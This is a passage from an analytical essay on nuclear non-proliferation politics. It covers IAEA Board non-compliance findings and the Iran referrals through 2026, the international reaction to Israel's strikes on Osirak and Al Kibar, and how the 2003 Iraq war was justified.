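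Alliance with the United States also fits the pattern. South Korea is a treaty ally and Egypt has long received American military aid, while none of the six states was an ally when the Board found it non-compliant. Board members do not publish their reasoning, so outsiders cannot rule out favouritism. But alliance cannot be the whole explanation, because in November 2004 the Board had not made a finding against Iran either. Britain, France and Germany were holding one back while they negotiated, and it would have looked absurd to declare South Korea non-compliant over a few grams while sparing Iran.

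The seriousness of the violations and the states' co-operation probably account for most of the difference. The Board could still have avoided the suspicion of favouritism by treating South Korea as it had treated Romania, with a finding of non-compliance, a report for information and no punishment. It did not, and Goldschmidt observed that Iran tried to exploit these inconsistencies in its own defence. He wanted the agency to clarify what counts as non-compliance. He also favoured generic Council resolutions, drafted in advance for any offender, so that the consequences would depend less on who the offender was. The Council has not adopted this proposal.

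An earlier article from the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, is more sympathetic to the Board. It argues that the Board's members had to decide whether each case affected peace and security, and that no two cases had been the same. This justifies discretion over which cases to report to the Council as threats, but it does not explain why the same kind of failure should count as non-compliance in one country and not in another.

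### Iran, 2003 to 2015

Soon after the Natanz enrichment plant became public, inspectors established that Iran had hidden enrichment research for some 18 years. The United States wanted the Board to report Iran to the Security Council at once. As PBS (2003) reported, European governments disagreed, and the resolution that all 35 members accepted in November 2003 did not report Iran to the Council. Iran's foreign ministry called the resolution proof of innocence. The American ambassador said that the Board had acknowledged Iran's past behaviour as non-compliance.

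The compromise lasted less than two years. Iran had suspended its enrichment work while it negotiated with the Europeans, but in August 2005 it restarted the conversion of uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. Scoop's *U.S. Believes Its Time To Report Iran to SC* quotes the next American ambassador, Gregory Schulte, as saying that "our statute requires us to make this report" to the Security Council. On 24 September the Board found that Iran's "many failures and breaches" amounted to non-compliance and raised questions within the Council's competence, but it put off the report. Only Venezuela voted against the finding, though Russia and China were among the twelve members that abstained.

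It sent the report in February 2006, after Iran had broken the agency's seals at Natanz and resumed enrichment research. This time Russia and China voted in favour. In July the Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, and in December it imposed the first sanctions with Resolution 1737. It had added three more rounds by June 2010. The sanctions restricted trade in nuclear and missile technology, froze assets and limited arms sales. The United Nations' *10168th Meeting (PM)*, an official summary of a later Council session, traces the current dispute to these resolutions.

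The Council imposed these sanctions under Article 41 of the UN Charter, so none of them authorised force. But from 2006 the Council forbade Iran to enrich uranium, even in a plant that inspectors visited regularly, while Brazil and Japan could go on enriching. Through a process that the Board's report had started, Iran lost a right it had shared with every other NPT member, at least for a time.

The 2015 nuclear deal gave part of that right back. Iran accepted close monitoring and a 3.67 per cent limit on enrichment, and the Council's Resolution 2231 suspended the earlier sanctions. Under an unusual procedure known as "snapback", any party to the deal could notify the Council of serious non-performance, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted sanctions could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not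 prevent their return by themselves.

### From the 2025 finding to the 2026 report

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the next year. When the United States tried to use snapback in 2020, nearly all the other Council members said it had lost the right to do so by leaving.

Meanwhile, inspectors had found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. Some of the leads came from documents Israeli agents had taken from a Tehran warehouse in 2018, but the inspectors collected the particles themselves. Western officials suspect the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003. From June 2020 the Board passed several resolutions calling on Iran to explain the traces, but none was a formal finding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*.

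On 12 June 2025, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, with nineteen governments voting in favour. In the draft resolution quoted by PBS, the Western sponsors blamed Iran for "many failures" since 2019 to co-operate over undeclared material and activities. They also wrote that the agency could not provide assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was peaceful, and that this was a question for the Security Council. Israel began bombing Iran the next day.

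In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes, and the sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China denied this. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that they disputed the three governments' standing to act and argued that all the sanctions had ended for good on 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Rudaw that more than 120 countries had adopted this view in a document of the Non-Aligned Movement. That number helps Iran politically, but those countries were not voting on the legal question in the Council.

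On the Western reading, Iran was under UN sanctions by the autumn of 2025, although the Board had not yet reported its latest finding. The sanctions came from the 2015 deal's own procedure and were based on Iran's breaches of that deal. According to ABP Live, the Board put off reporting its finding three times, in September and November 2025 and in March 2026.

The IAEA Board finally voted on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger opposed the resolution, eight governments abstained, and one could not vote because it was behind with its dues, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman replied, in a bne IntelliNews report, that American and Israeli attacks had caused the supposed violations, and that about a third of the Board had withheld its support.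 He is right about the vote and partly right about the attacks, since inspectors lost access to the bombed sites because of the war and Iran's response to it. But the original finding predates the war and concerns the uranium traces, as The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* pointed out.

### What the Council has done since

The Council met the day after the Board's vote, and its members argued about whether they should be meeting. Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reported that the Council's sanctions committee for Iran had not met in the year since its revival, because Russia and China do not accept that it exists. On 17 September the two countries vetoed an American draft, supported by eleven members, to extend the panel of experts meant to help the committee. The panel had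 no experts because Russia and China had already rejected eight candidates, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Britain maintained that the sanctions were still binding on every UN member.

The General Assembly debated the veto on 1 October, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reported. The Assembly has held such debates since 2022, but it cannot overturn a veto.

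On 27 October Russia and China tried to stop the Security Council from discussing Iran, but lost the vote eleven to two. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so they could not keep Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, from briefing the members. He urged Iran to account for 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* quotes Iran's representative complaining of a "double standard in which the aggressor is shielded with impunity". The Council imposed no measures on Iran at the meeting.

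Grossi sent another report to the Board and the Council on 13 November. Tabnak, an Iranian news site, published a Persian text of it in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) and noted that the agency's inability to verify Iran's stockpile did not prove that Iran had diverted any of it. Five days after sending the report, Grossi proposed "gradual, technical steps" to get inspectors back, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

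The Board's report was mainly of political value, as a formal statement by 23 governments that Iran was in breach. It is hard to see what else it could have added. If the Western governments are right, the Council's strictest Iran resolutions were already back in force. Russia and China hold that the Council has closed the file, in which case reopening it would take a new resolution, which they would veto.

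### Does a finding make a state an outlaw?

There is a good case that it can. In Smetana's theory, stigma requires a broken norm and an audience with the standing to condemn the breach, and a Board finding supplies both. It replaces one government's suspicion with an international body's decision, which other governments can then cite for purposes the Board never voted on. Iran International's *Russia, China reject Iran sanctions at Security Council showdown* reported that in December 2025, six months after American bombers struck Iran, an American envoy defended the UN sanctions by pointing to Iran's "continued noncompliance". Someone defending the bombing could use the same words. The coalition that invaded Iraq in 2003 relied on the Security Council's declaration, in Resolution 1441, that Iraq was in breach of its disarmament duties.

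The agency rejects any such role. "Our reports reflect technical facts, not political judgments," Grossi said in Arab News' *Iran ‘is not and was not’ developing nuclear weapons*, and he has denied that the reports contributed to the conflict. He has a strong case on the facts. Inspectors did find uranium where Iran had declared none, and a hostile government's interest in that result does not make it false. A finding also doesn't have to damage a state's standing permanently. Romania joined NATO twelve years after the finding against it, and the finding against Libya came while Washington was restoring relations with the country.

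The technical defence is weaker on the choice and timing of cases. The Board reported Libya less than three months after its confession. It took more than two years to report Iran the first time, and fifteen months to report it again after the 2025 finding. It never made a finding against South Korea. Governments, not laboratory results, determined those intervals, usually to help a negotiation or put pressure on a stalled one.

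The Board also has little power to judge some states. It can rule on whether Iran hid uranium because Iran accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, so the Board cannot find that they broke such an agreement by making bombs. The five nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only at sites they choose.

Governments continue to protect their friends after the vote. Russia and China shielded Syria in 2011 and are shielding Iran now, and Russia's veto in March 2024 ended 14 years of expert monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea. Western governments tend to protect their friends earlier, by not proposing a finding. Either way, a state with the right patron can avoid the consequences. A government that wants to attack may even find a blocked report more useful than one the Council acts on, because it can say that the breach is official and that the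 Council has refused to deal with it.

But a finding has been neither necessary nor sufficient for a strike. The Board made two findings against North Korea, and no state bombed it. The Board had made none against Iraq when Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor in 1981. Israel bombed Syria's reactor almost four years before the Board decided that Syria should have declared it.

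## How did the world react to the bombings of Osirak and Al Kibar?

Israel destroyed Osirak, an unfinished reactor in Iraq, in June 1981 and Al Kibar, another in Syria, in September 2007. Both times it attacked by surprise and did not go to the Security Council first. The Council unanimously condemned the first raid twelve days later, but it held no debate on the second, and hardly any government protested. Some lawyers have since argued that this silence shows growing acceptance of strikes on secret nuclear plants.

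### The reactor at Osirak

In 1976 France agreed to sell Iraq a large research reactor, a smaller one to go beside it, training for its staff and 72 kilograms of uranium fuel enriched to 93 per cent, all for about $300 million. Construction began in 1979 at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad.

Iraq could have tried to get bomb material from the reactor by taking the fuel, which was already bomb grade, or by placing natural uranium around the core and extracting the plutonium that formed there. France reportedly limited the first risk by allowing no more than 24 kilograms of fuel in Iraq at a time. Anthony Fainberg, a physicist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, wrote that the site held barely enough for one bomb, and that hundreds of foreign technicians would have noticed the Iraqis preparing it.

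The plutonium route was harder. Spector and Cohen, who compare the two raids in *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor*, write that Osirak's size and design suited research. To make plutonium secretly, the Iraqis would have had to put uranium targets around the core and remove them between inspections. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who visited the damaged reactor in 1982, thought it would have taken decades to collect enough for a weapon.

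The case against Iraq depended more on its intentions and on doubts about the inspectors. Iraq had asked for a reprocessing plant as well as the gas-graphite reactor that France refused to sell. Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector, told a US Senate committee that safeguards covered only part of the Iraqi installation. The agency's director general, Sigvard Eklund, replied that Richter had never inspected Osirak and that the safeguards were effective. The Israelis also had their own nuclear history in mind. Ze'ev Raz, who led the raid, said in 2010 that Iraq could have done "exactly what we did in Dimona".

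Saddam Hussein may well have wanted a bomb, but a reactor with many French technicians on site would have been a slow and conspicuous way to get one. Israel's head of military intelligence, Yehoshua Saguy, thought Iraq needed five to ten years to produce the material for a bomb, and he wanted to keep looking for a peaceful solution. Prime Minister Menachem Begin relied on a worst-case estimate of one to two years. His cabinet approved the attack in October 1980 by ten votes to six.

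Iran bombed the Osirak site at Tuwaitha before Israel did. On 30 September 1980, eight days after Iraq invaded Iran, two Iranian Phantom jets attacked the buildings around the reactor, because the Iranians feared that the reactor itself might already contain fuel. The attack delayed work by about three months. Iran was already fighting off an invasion, so it did not have to justify the attack by arguing that Iraq might one day build a bomb.

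### Begin's defence of the raid

On Sunday 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s dropped sixteen bombs on Osirak in less than two minutes, and at least half of them hit the reactor dome. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer in his mid-twenties, Damien Chaussepied.

Begin took full responsibility at a press conference two days later and called the raid "anticipatory self-defense at its best". He said Saddam Hussein would have had three to five bombs within four years at most, and warned of another Holocaust. In a television interview the following week, he said the attack would be "a precedent for every future government in Israel". This became known as the Begin Doctrine, the policy that Israel will use force if necessary to stop an enemy from developing weapons of mass destruction. The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* links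 the 2007 raid and Israel's 2025 attack on Iran to this doctrine.

Chachko (2018), in *The Al-Kibar Strike*, quotes the letter in which Israel defended itself to the Security Council. The letter made three claims:

- Iraq had designed the reactor to produce bombs of the Hiroshima size, and their target would be Israel.
- The reactor was about to start up, and bombing it after that would have spread radioactive fallout among civilians.
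- Israel had attacked on a Sunday, when the foreign experts were away, and had harmed none of them.

Israel's representative told the Council that this was self-defence under Article 51.

The second claim was the last-chance argument for preventive strikes, and it rested on doubtful facts. French technicians did not expect to start the reactor until the end of 1981. An analyst at the US Congressional Research Service concluded that bombing it while it was running would most likely not have exposed people in Baghdad to lethal radiation, though people at the site might have received some. Israel probably had more time than it said, and less to fear from waiting. The third claim was false, since hundreds of foreigners were still at the plant and one of them, Chaussepied, died. Israel later agreed to compensate his family.

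Even if the whole letter had been accurate, the raid would have failed the *Caroline* test. Begin's best reply was that a country as small as Israel could not survive being wrong about a nuclear threat. But any other small country with a hostile neighbour could make the same argument, including Iraq, since Israel already had nuclear weapons.

### Resolution 487

Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, called the Osirak raid a grave breach of international law. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador to the UN, compared it to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Privately, President Reagan objected more to the method than to the aim, writing in his diary that Begin should have told the United States and France, because "we could have done something to remove the threat".

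The Council listened to about 40 speeches in a week, all of them fiercely critical of Israel, and voted on 19 June. In the UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)*, its members:

- strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter;
- called on Israel not to carry out or threaten any more such attacks;
- described the raid as a serious threat to the whole IAEA safeguards system;
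- recognised Iraq's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes;
- called on Israel "urgently" to place its own nuclear facilities under safeguards;
- considered Iraq entitled to redress.

All fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States and the Soviet Union, voted to condemn Israel, an American ally, for bombing Osirak, according to the Council's voting record. The Council treated Israel as the lawbreaker and Iraq as an NPT member in good standing.

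The Security Council cited the Charter's ban on force but did not discuss Article 51, so it rejected Israel's claim of self-defence without explaining how early a state may act in self-defence. It stressed that Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities and that the IAEA was satisfied with how they had worked. From this, a lawyer could later argue that a state with a hidden reactor deserved less protection, although the ban makes no such distinction.

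Israel faced little punishment for the raid on Osirak. The UN Security Council imposed no sanctions, which Iraq's foreign minister blamed on American protection. The United States delayed the delivery of some F-16s to Israel by two months. In September, the IAEA's member states suspended technical aid to Israel but rejected a proposal to expel it. In November, the General Assembly condemned the raid by 109 votes to 2, with 34 abstentions, and called it "unprecedented", although Iran had bombed the same site the year before.

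Israel never complied with the Council's call for safeguards. As Spector and Cohen pointed out, opening all its facilities to inspectors would have forced it to give up the arsenal it was widely thought to have. Iraq was still demanding compensation in 2009.

### Al Kibar

Syria built its reactor in a desert canyon near the Euphrates and did not declare it to the IAEA. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from the U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), which intelligence officials gave seven months after the raid. The officials believed North Korean nuclear specialists had been working with Syria since about 1997 and that construction had begun in 2001. American analysts found the building on satellite images in 2005 or 2006 but could not tell what it was. Thin outer walls and a false roof disguised its shape.

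In the spring of 2007 the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts to the satellite images. The photographs showed a gas-cooled graphite reactor much like the one at Yongbyon, and only North Korea had built that type in the previous 35 years. The building had no power lines for supplying electricity and was poorly suited to research. The officials said North Korea had helped for "cash".

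The US intelligence officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear matters. At the time of the raid, they had only medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build this particular reactor. They also believed that its plutonium was meant for weapons, but with low confidence, because they had found no weapon design work and no reprocessing plant in the area. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued the same day as their briefing, left out these confidence levels and said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes.

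President George W. Bush later said that the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had asked him to bomb Al Kibar, and that he declined because his intelligence agencies would not confirm a weapons programme. American officials had good reason to be cautious, having gone to war in Iraq over weapons that did not exist. Washington preferred to get the reactor dismantled through diplomacy backed by a threat of force. Israel regarded the reactor as a threat to its existence and decided to act alone. American officials insisted that Israel had neither asked for a "green light" nor received one. Chachko, relying on accounts that Israelis gave in 2018, wrote that the United States had turned a blind eye and implicitly encouraged the raid. That would be compatible with Bush's refusal to bomb the reactor himself.

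Early on 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor building at Al Kibar before Syria had loaded any fuel. The Syrians blew up what was left on 10 October, buried the debris and put a new building on top. President Bashar al-Assad said Israel had hit an unfinished military building, and his officials denied that there had been a reactor.

Israel did not admit the attack on Al Kibar for more than ten years. Its military censor stopped local journalists from reporting Israel's role unless they attributed it to foreign sources. The Arms Control Association's *Israel Confirms Syria Reactor Strike* quotes Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's statement of 21 March 2018 that Israel had "prevented Syria from developing nuclear capability". Former officials said then that they had wanted to let Assad deny everything, so that he would not feel obliged to retaliate. The US government had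 kept quiet for the same reason.

### Condemnation and silence

| | Osirak, 1981 | Al Kibar, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | French research reactor, declared | North Korean type suited to plutonium production, undeclared |
| IAEA inspections before the raid | Yes | No |
| Response of the bombed state | Complained to the Security Council the next day | Complained about its airspace, denied having a reactor |
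| Israel's public position | Claimed self-defence | Silence until 2018, and no legal claim then |
| Security Council | Condemned Israel, 15–0 | No debate |
| General Assembly | Condemned Israel, 109–2 | Its disarmament committee did not discuss the raid |
| IAEA | Board condemned Israel | Director general criticised Israel, then investigated Syria |

Spector and Cohen found that North Korea was the only state to condemn the 2007 raid on Al Kibar at the time. Almost nobody outside the governments involved was supposed to know what Israel had hit, so some journalists took the condemnation as a sign that North Koreans had been working there. No Arab government commented, which the Egyptian weekly *Al-Ahram* called the "synchronized silence of the Arab world".

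The silence continued after the American briefing in April 2008. The Security Council met the next day to discuss stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and no one mentioned the raid. NPT members then met in Geneva, where Syria made a formal statement but did not complain about the attack. But the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, criticised Israel for using force before his inspectors could establish the facts, and both Israel and the United States for withholding their evidence. He also pointed out that Syria should have declared any reactor it was building, and the IAEA's Board based its 2011 finding against Syria on that obligation.

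### Why hardly anyone protested

Some observers thought governments had become more willing to accept preventive strikes. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, suggested that the silence after the Al Kibar bombing amounted to a degree of approval, as Defense Daily's *Silence Signals World Approval Of Israeli Air Strike* reported. Spector and Cohen were more cautious but suspected the same. By 2007 Iraq, Iran and North Korea had all broken their safeguards agreements, and Iran was defying two rounds of UN Security Council sanctions. If Israel had taken its evidence to the IAEA, Syria could have delayed the inspectors, cleared the site or surrounded it with air defences.

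These are good reasons why a government might have approved of the raid, but there is little evidence that many did. Governments were almost as quiet about Syria's reactor as about Israel's attack. In Geneva, only the United States and Canada are known to have accused Syria of breaking its obligations, and neither mentioned the bombing. Silence about the raid need not have meant approval, since few people would say that silence about the secret reactor did. Most governments seem to have wanted to avoid the whole subject.

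Syria's secrecy made the raid on Al Kibar easier to ignore. In 1981 governments could defend Iraq by defending the inspection system, which Israel had in effect declared worthless. Anyone who defended Syria in 2008 would have had to explain why it had hidden a reactor from the same inspectors. This does not explain the muted reaction in the first seven months after the raid, though, when the press had reported a nuclear target but neither Israel nor the United States had confirmed it.

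Syria's denial fits both periods better. Iraq demanded a response from the Security Council, while Syria complained only about the violation of its airspace and some explosives dropped in the desert. Syria could hardly ask the Council to condemn the destruction of a reactor it said did not exist, and other governments had little reason to object more strongly than Syria did. Nabil Fahmy, an Egyptian ambassador, said in June 2008 that countries in the region had kept quiet because they had so little official information.

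Israel's silence in 2007 also made it easier for other governments to say nothing, because Israel had not announced a doctrine for them to reject. In 1981 Begin had announced one and promised to act on it again, so governments that said nothing might have seemed to accept it. Israel had also prepared several important governments in 2007 by sharing its evidence with them, according to Israeli press reports.

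Syria's isolation probably mattered as well. Many Arab governments distrusted Assad for his ties to Iran, and some were probably relieved that his project was gone. But even Iran, Syria's closest ally, said very little, perhaps because it did not want to draw attention to its own nuclear programme.

The two cases differ in so many ways that nobody can isolate the effect of any single difference. Syria's denial and Israel's silence explain the timing best, and the fact that Syria had hidden the reactor helps explain why governments stayed quiet once they knew more. The theory that states had changed their minds about preventive strikes has the least direct support, because almost none of them said they had.

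### Can silence change the law?

Customary international law develops from what states do because they believe the law allows or requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. A new right to bomb nuclear plants would need both the practice and the belief. The argument over Al Kibar is about whether states' silence about the strike can count as that belief.

The Arms Control Law blog post *Syria Update, and the Evolution of a Right of Counterproliferation-Oriented Preemptive Self-Defense* (2013) concluded that the facts of 2007 "probably support general acquiescence". Chachko was more cautious and thought it would be unwise to treat every silent government as a supporter, but she expected lawyers and politicians to cite the contrast with 1981 in later disputes.

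*Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence* (Opinio Juris, 2018), written in reply to her, argued that the silence had no legal effect. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that it could not attribute legal views to states that had not put those views forward themselves. Israel had never offered a legal justification for the raid, even in 2018, and may have believed the raid was illegal, so other states had no legal claim to accept.

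Chachko answered with a draft rule from the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law. Under that rule, a failure to react over time may count as acceptance if states were able to react and "the circumstances called for some reaction". She argued that an air raid on another country might call for a reaction even if the attacker gave no reasons. Her opponent replied that governments cannot be expected to guess at a legal claim and then deny it. That objection seems right, at least for the months when most governments had no official account of what Israel had bombed. Chachko's argument is stronger for the period after 2018, but Netanyahu had still stated a policy, not a legal right.

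Treating silence as consent is also dangerous in practice, because a government could then lose a legal protection by failing to comment on someone else's war. *Quantum of Silence* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019) found that most conduct and claims concerning the use of force get no public response from other states. Scholars who give that silence legal weight usually do so to support broader rights to attack. The paper concluded that no amount of silence has clear legal force. The Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* also found no appreciable support in either raid for a new right to strike.

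The silence after Al Kibar shows that a government can bomb a secret reactor and face almost no diplomatic penalty if the country it attacks has its own reasons to keep quiet. That may matter more to a government planning a strike than the state of customary law.

It did not last, either. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, had rejected pre-emptive self-defence in 2005, and at its Tehran summit in August 2012 it condemned the attack on Syria as a "flagrant violation of the UN Charter". The same document welcomed Syria's co-operation with the IAEA, a year after the Board's finding.

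## How was Iraq presented as a threat that justified war in 2003?

Israel bombed Osirak and Al Kibar without warning, whereas American and British leaders argued for more than six months before invading Iraq that Saddam Hussein's weapons justified a war. They asked the US Congress, the British House of Commons and the UN Security Council to agree, and only the Council refused. The invasion began on 20 March 2003, and the invaders found none of the stockpiles their leaders had described.

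### Securitization theory

Securitization means presenting an issue as an existential threat so that an audience accepts measures outside the normal rules. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and their approach is known as the Copenhagen School. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that they kept the traditional view that security concerns survival, but studied how people come to see an issue as a matter of survival.

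In their account, a speaker, usually a political leader, declares that something valuable, such as the nation, is in mortal danger. The speaker says there is no time for ordinary politics and asks for exceptional powers. If the audience accepts this, the issue has been securitized; otherwise, the speaker has only made a "securitizing move". Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver, in which securitization creates a shared understanding that enables "a call for urgent and exceptional measures".

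Wæver took the idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some statements are also actions. For example, saying "I promise" is making a promise. Oren and Solomon (2014), in *WMD, WMD, WMD*, noted that the 1998 book is unclear about whether securitization works like this or like persuasion, which takes time and may fail.

Later scholars revised the theory. Thierry Balzacq argued that the outcome depends on the circumstances, the audience's state of mind and the speaker's power. A president who can cite secret intelligence has an advantage over a critic who cannot see it. Wertman and Kaunert (2023) thought the theory needed a better account of which audiences a leader must persuade, and why. Floyd, in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, questioned the Copenhagen School's picture of an executive that acts alone and outside the rules, since few governments now work that way.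 The Iraq case supports her point, because President George W. Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, both asked their legislatures for a vote.

A common objection is that the theory gives no way to tell whether a threat is real. It treats "Iraq has weapons of mass destruction" as an act that may create a sense of danger, and sets aside whether the statement is true. Its defenders reply that even a real danger needs someone to present it before a government will act, and that the theory explains this step. That is fair, and the theory can help explain how leaders made their case. But people deciding whether to support a war in 2003 mainly needed to know whether Iraq had the weapons, and they needed ordinary evidence to judge that.

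### One threat out of three

The case for war combined Iraq's dictatorship, its suspected weapons and the danger of terrorism. None of these would have been enough alone. Many other dictators were cruel, and according to Litwak, the US government had counted more than 20 countries in 1989 that had chemical weapons or could make them. Al-Qaeda had attacked the United States on 11 September 2001, but it was not an Iraqi organisation and had no nuclear weapons.

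President Bush linked rogue states, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction in a series of speeches. Three months after the September 11 attacks, he called rogue states the most likely source of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons for terrorists. In January 2002 he named Iraq as part of an "axis of evil". At the West Point military academy that June, he said containment could not work when "unbalanced dictators" might fire such weapons on missiles or secretly give them to terrorists. In September, the National Security Strategy made this argument official policy, committing the United States to act against threats "before they are fully formed".

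The usual case for deterrence is that a government will not use a terrible weapon if it expects to be destroyed in return. Advocates of war replied that dictators might be too irrational to care, that terrorists had no territory to threaten, and that a dictator might pass terrorists a weapon in the hope that nobody would trace it to him. Clinton's defence secretary, William Perry, had already made part of this argument in 1996, when he warned of a rogue state that "may be impossible to deter".

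A year after the invasion, Record objected in *Nuclear Deterrence, Preventive War, and Counterproliferation* that the administration had treated all rogue states and terrorist groups as a single threat. A government has cities, an army and its own survival to lose. He noted that no rogue state had ever used weapons of mass destruction against an enemy able to retaliate in kind. Iraq did not use chemical weapons against Israel or the American-led coalition in 1991, which he attributed partly to the threat of nuclear retaliation.

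The CIA also doubted that Iraq was about to help terrorists attack the United States. In a letter to the Senate on 7 October 2002, it judged that Saddam was holding back from such attacks for now, but would be more likely to help terrorists use chemical or biological weapons if he thought he could no longer prevent an American invasion. On this assessment, the war could provoke the kind of attack it was supposed to prevent. That evening, President Bush warned in Cincinnati that final proof of Iraq's intentions might come as "a mushroom cloud".

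### Congress and the American public

The White House set up a group in August 2002 to promote the war. Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, explained the campaign's timing by telling the *New York Times* that "you don't introduce new products in August". On 8 September the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, used the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" 13 times in one CNN interview, by Oren and Solomon's count. In the seven months from then until the invasion, the phrase appeared in about 100 *New York Times* articles a month, up from 27 in the seven months before.

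The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" made Iraq's suspected arsenal sound worse than it was, because it covers everything from mustard gas to a hydrogen bomb. Iraq was suspected of having chemical and biological weapons and of wanting a nuclear one, but few people believed it had a nuclear weapon already. American newspapers had not used the term when Iraq was gassing Iranians and Kurds in the 1980s.

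The House of Representatives authorised force, as the president had asked, by 296 votes to 133 on 10 October 2002, and the Senate agreed the next day by 77 to 23. Democrats were divided. Most of those in the House voted against the resolution, but their leader there, Dick Gephardt, had advised the president to make the threat "graphic", and Senator John Kerry said he would vote for the resolution because weapons of mass destruction in Saddam's hands were a grave threat.

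It is harder to show that the campaign persuaded the public. Throughout 2002 and early 2003, just under 60 per cent of Americans supported an invasion in polls and just over a third opposed it. The publicity drive of September 2002 barely changed these figures. Oren and Solomon concluded that people accepted the threat by taking part in creating it, not by being persuaded. People repeated the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" together, like a crowd singing along at a concert, whether or not they wanted a war. Senator Bob Graham, for example, used it seven times on the same CNN programme as Rice and later voted against the war.

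This explanation fits the steady polls, but it is hard to disprove because it counts even opponents of the war as part of the chorus. A simpler explanation is that most Americans had already made up their minds. They had just lived through the attacks of 2001, and their government had treated Saddam as an enemy since 1990. In 1998 Congress had made his removal official American policy. The campaign may have mattered more to politicians, who had to vote on the record a few weeks before an election.

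### Powell's presentation

The Security Council was the audience least willing to accept Washington's claims without proof. On 8 November 2002 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which declared that Iraq was in "material breach" of its disarmament obligations and gave it "a final opportunity" to comply. Inspectors returned to Iraq later that month for the first time since 1998. Iraq had until 8 December to fully declare its weapons programmes, and it submitted about 12,000 pages on 7 December.

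Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the American evidence to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. According to the verbatim record of the *4701st meeting* (2003), he said he was offering "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence". He played three intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and cited defectors. He mainly claimed that Iraq had at least seven mobile factories for biological weapons, held between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agent and was actively trying to enrich uranium. He then said Iraq had links with al-Qaeda, and ended with its massacres of Kurds in the 1980s, which he treated as evidence of how Saddam would behave towards other countries.

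Much of the speech was about concealment. Powell argued that the Council had placed the burden of proof on Iraq, and that inspectors "are not detectives". He was right that Iraq had once admitted to making 8,500 litres of anthrax and had never shown convincingly what became of it. This breached Iraq's obligations, but the missing records did not prove that the anthrax still existed.

The intercepts were more ambiguous than Powell made them sound. In one, an Iraqi officer passed on an order to "inspect the scrap areas and the abandoned areas" in case they held forbidden ammunition. When Powell repeated the message to the Council, he described it as an order to "clear out all of the areas" and make sure nothing was there, words that do not appear in the translation his delegation had just shown. Ten days before the recorded conversation, Iraq had promised the inspectors that it would search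 for leftover chemical warheads, so the officer may have been acting on that promise.

American opinion of the speech depended partly on what people thought Powell had to prove. In *Powell's U.N. Speech*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Phillips (2003) conceded that there was no "smoking gun" but said Powell only needed to show that Iraq was not co-operating. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment called his case "powerful, but partial and incomplete", and noted that Council members hardly needed convincing that Saddam was a liar. Both were probably right about the evidence of deception, and the disagreement was over whether deception justified an invasion.

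### The inspectors and the Council

In January, Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, told the Security Council that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament, a statement Powell quoted at the start of his speech. Over the next six weeks, Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, which handled the nuclear inspections, reported better co-operation and still found no stockpiles.

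On 14 February Blix questioned one of Powell's best exhibits, photographs of the Taji weapons depot, where trucks supposedly used for chemical weapons had disappeared by the time inspectors arrived. Blix said that the pictures were taken weeks apart and that the movement could just as easily have been routine. He also warned against assuming that weapons existed merely because Iraq had not accounted for them. But he did not say that the inspectors had never faced any obstacles, as an Iraqi rebuttal of Powell's speech, carried by ReliefWeb, claimed.

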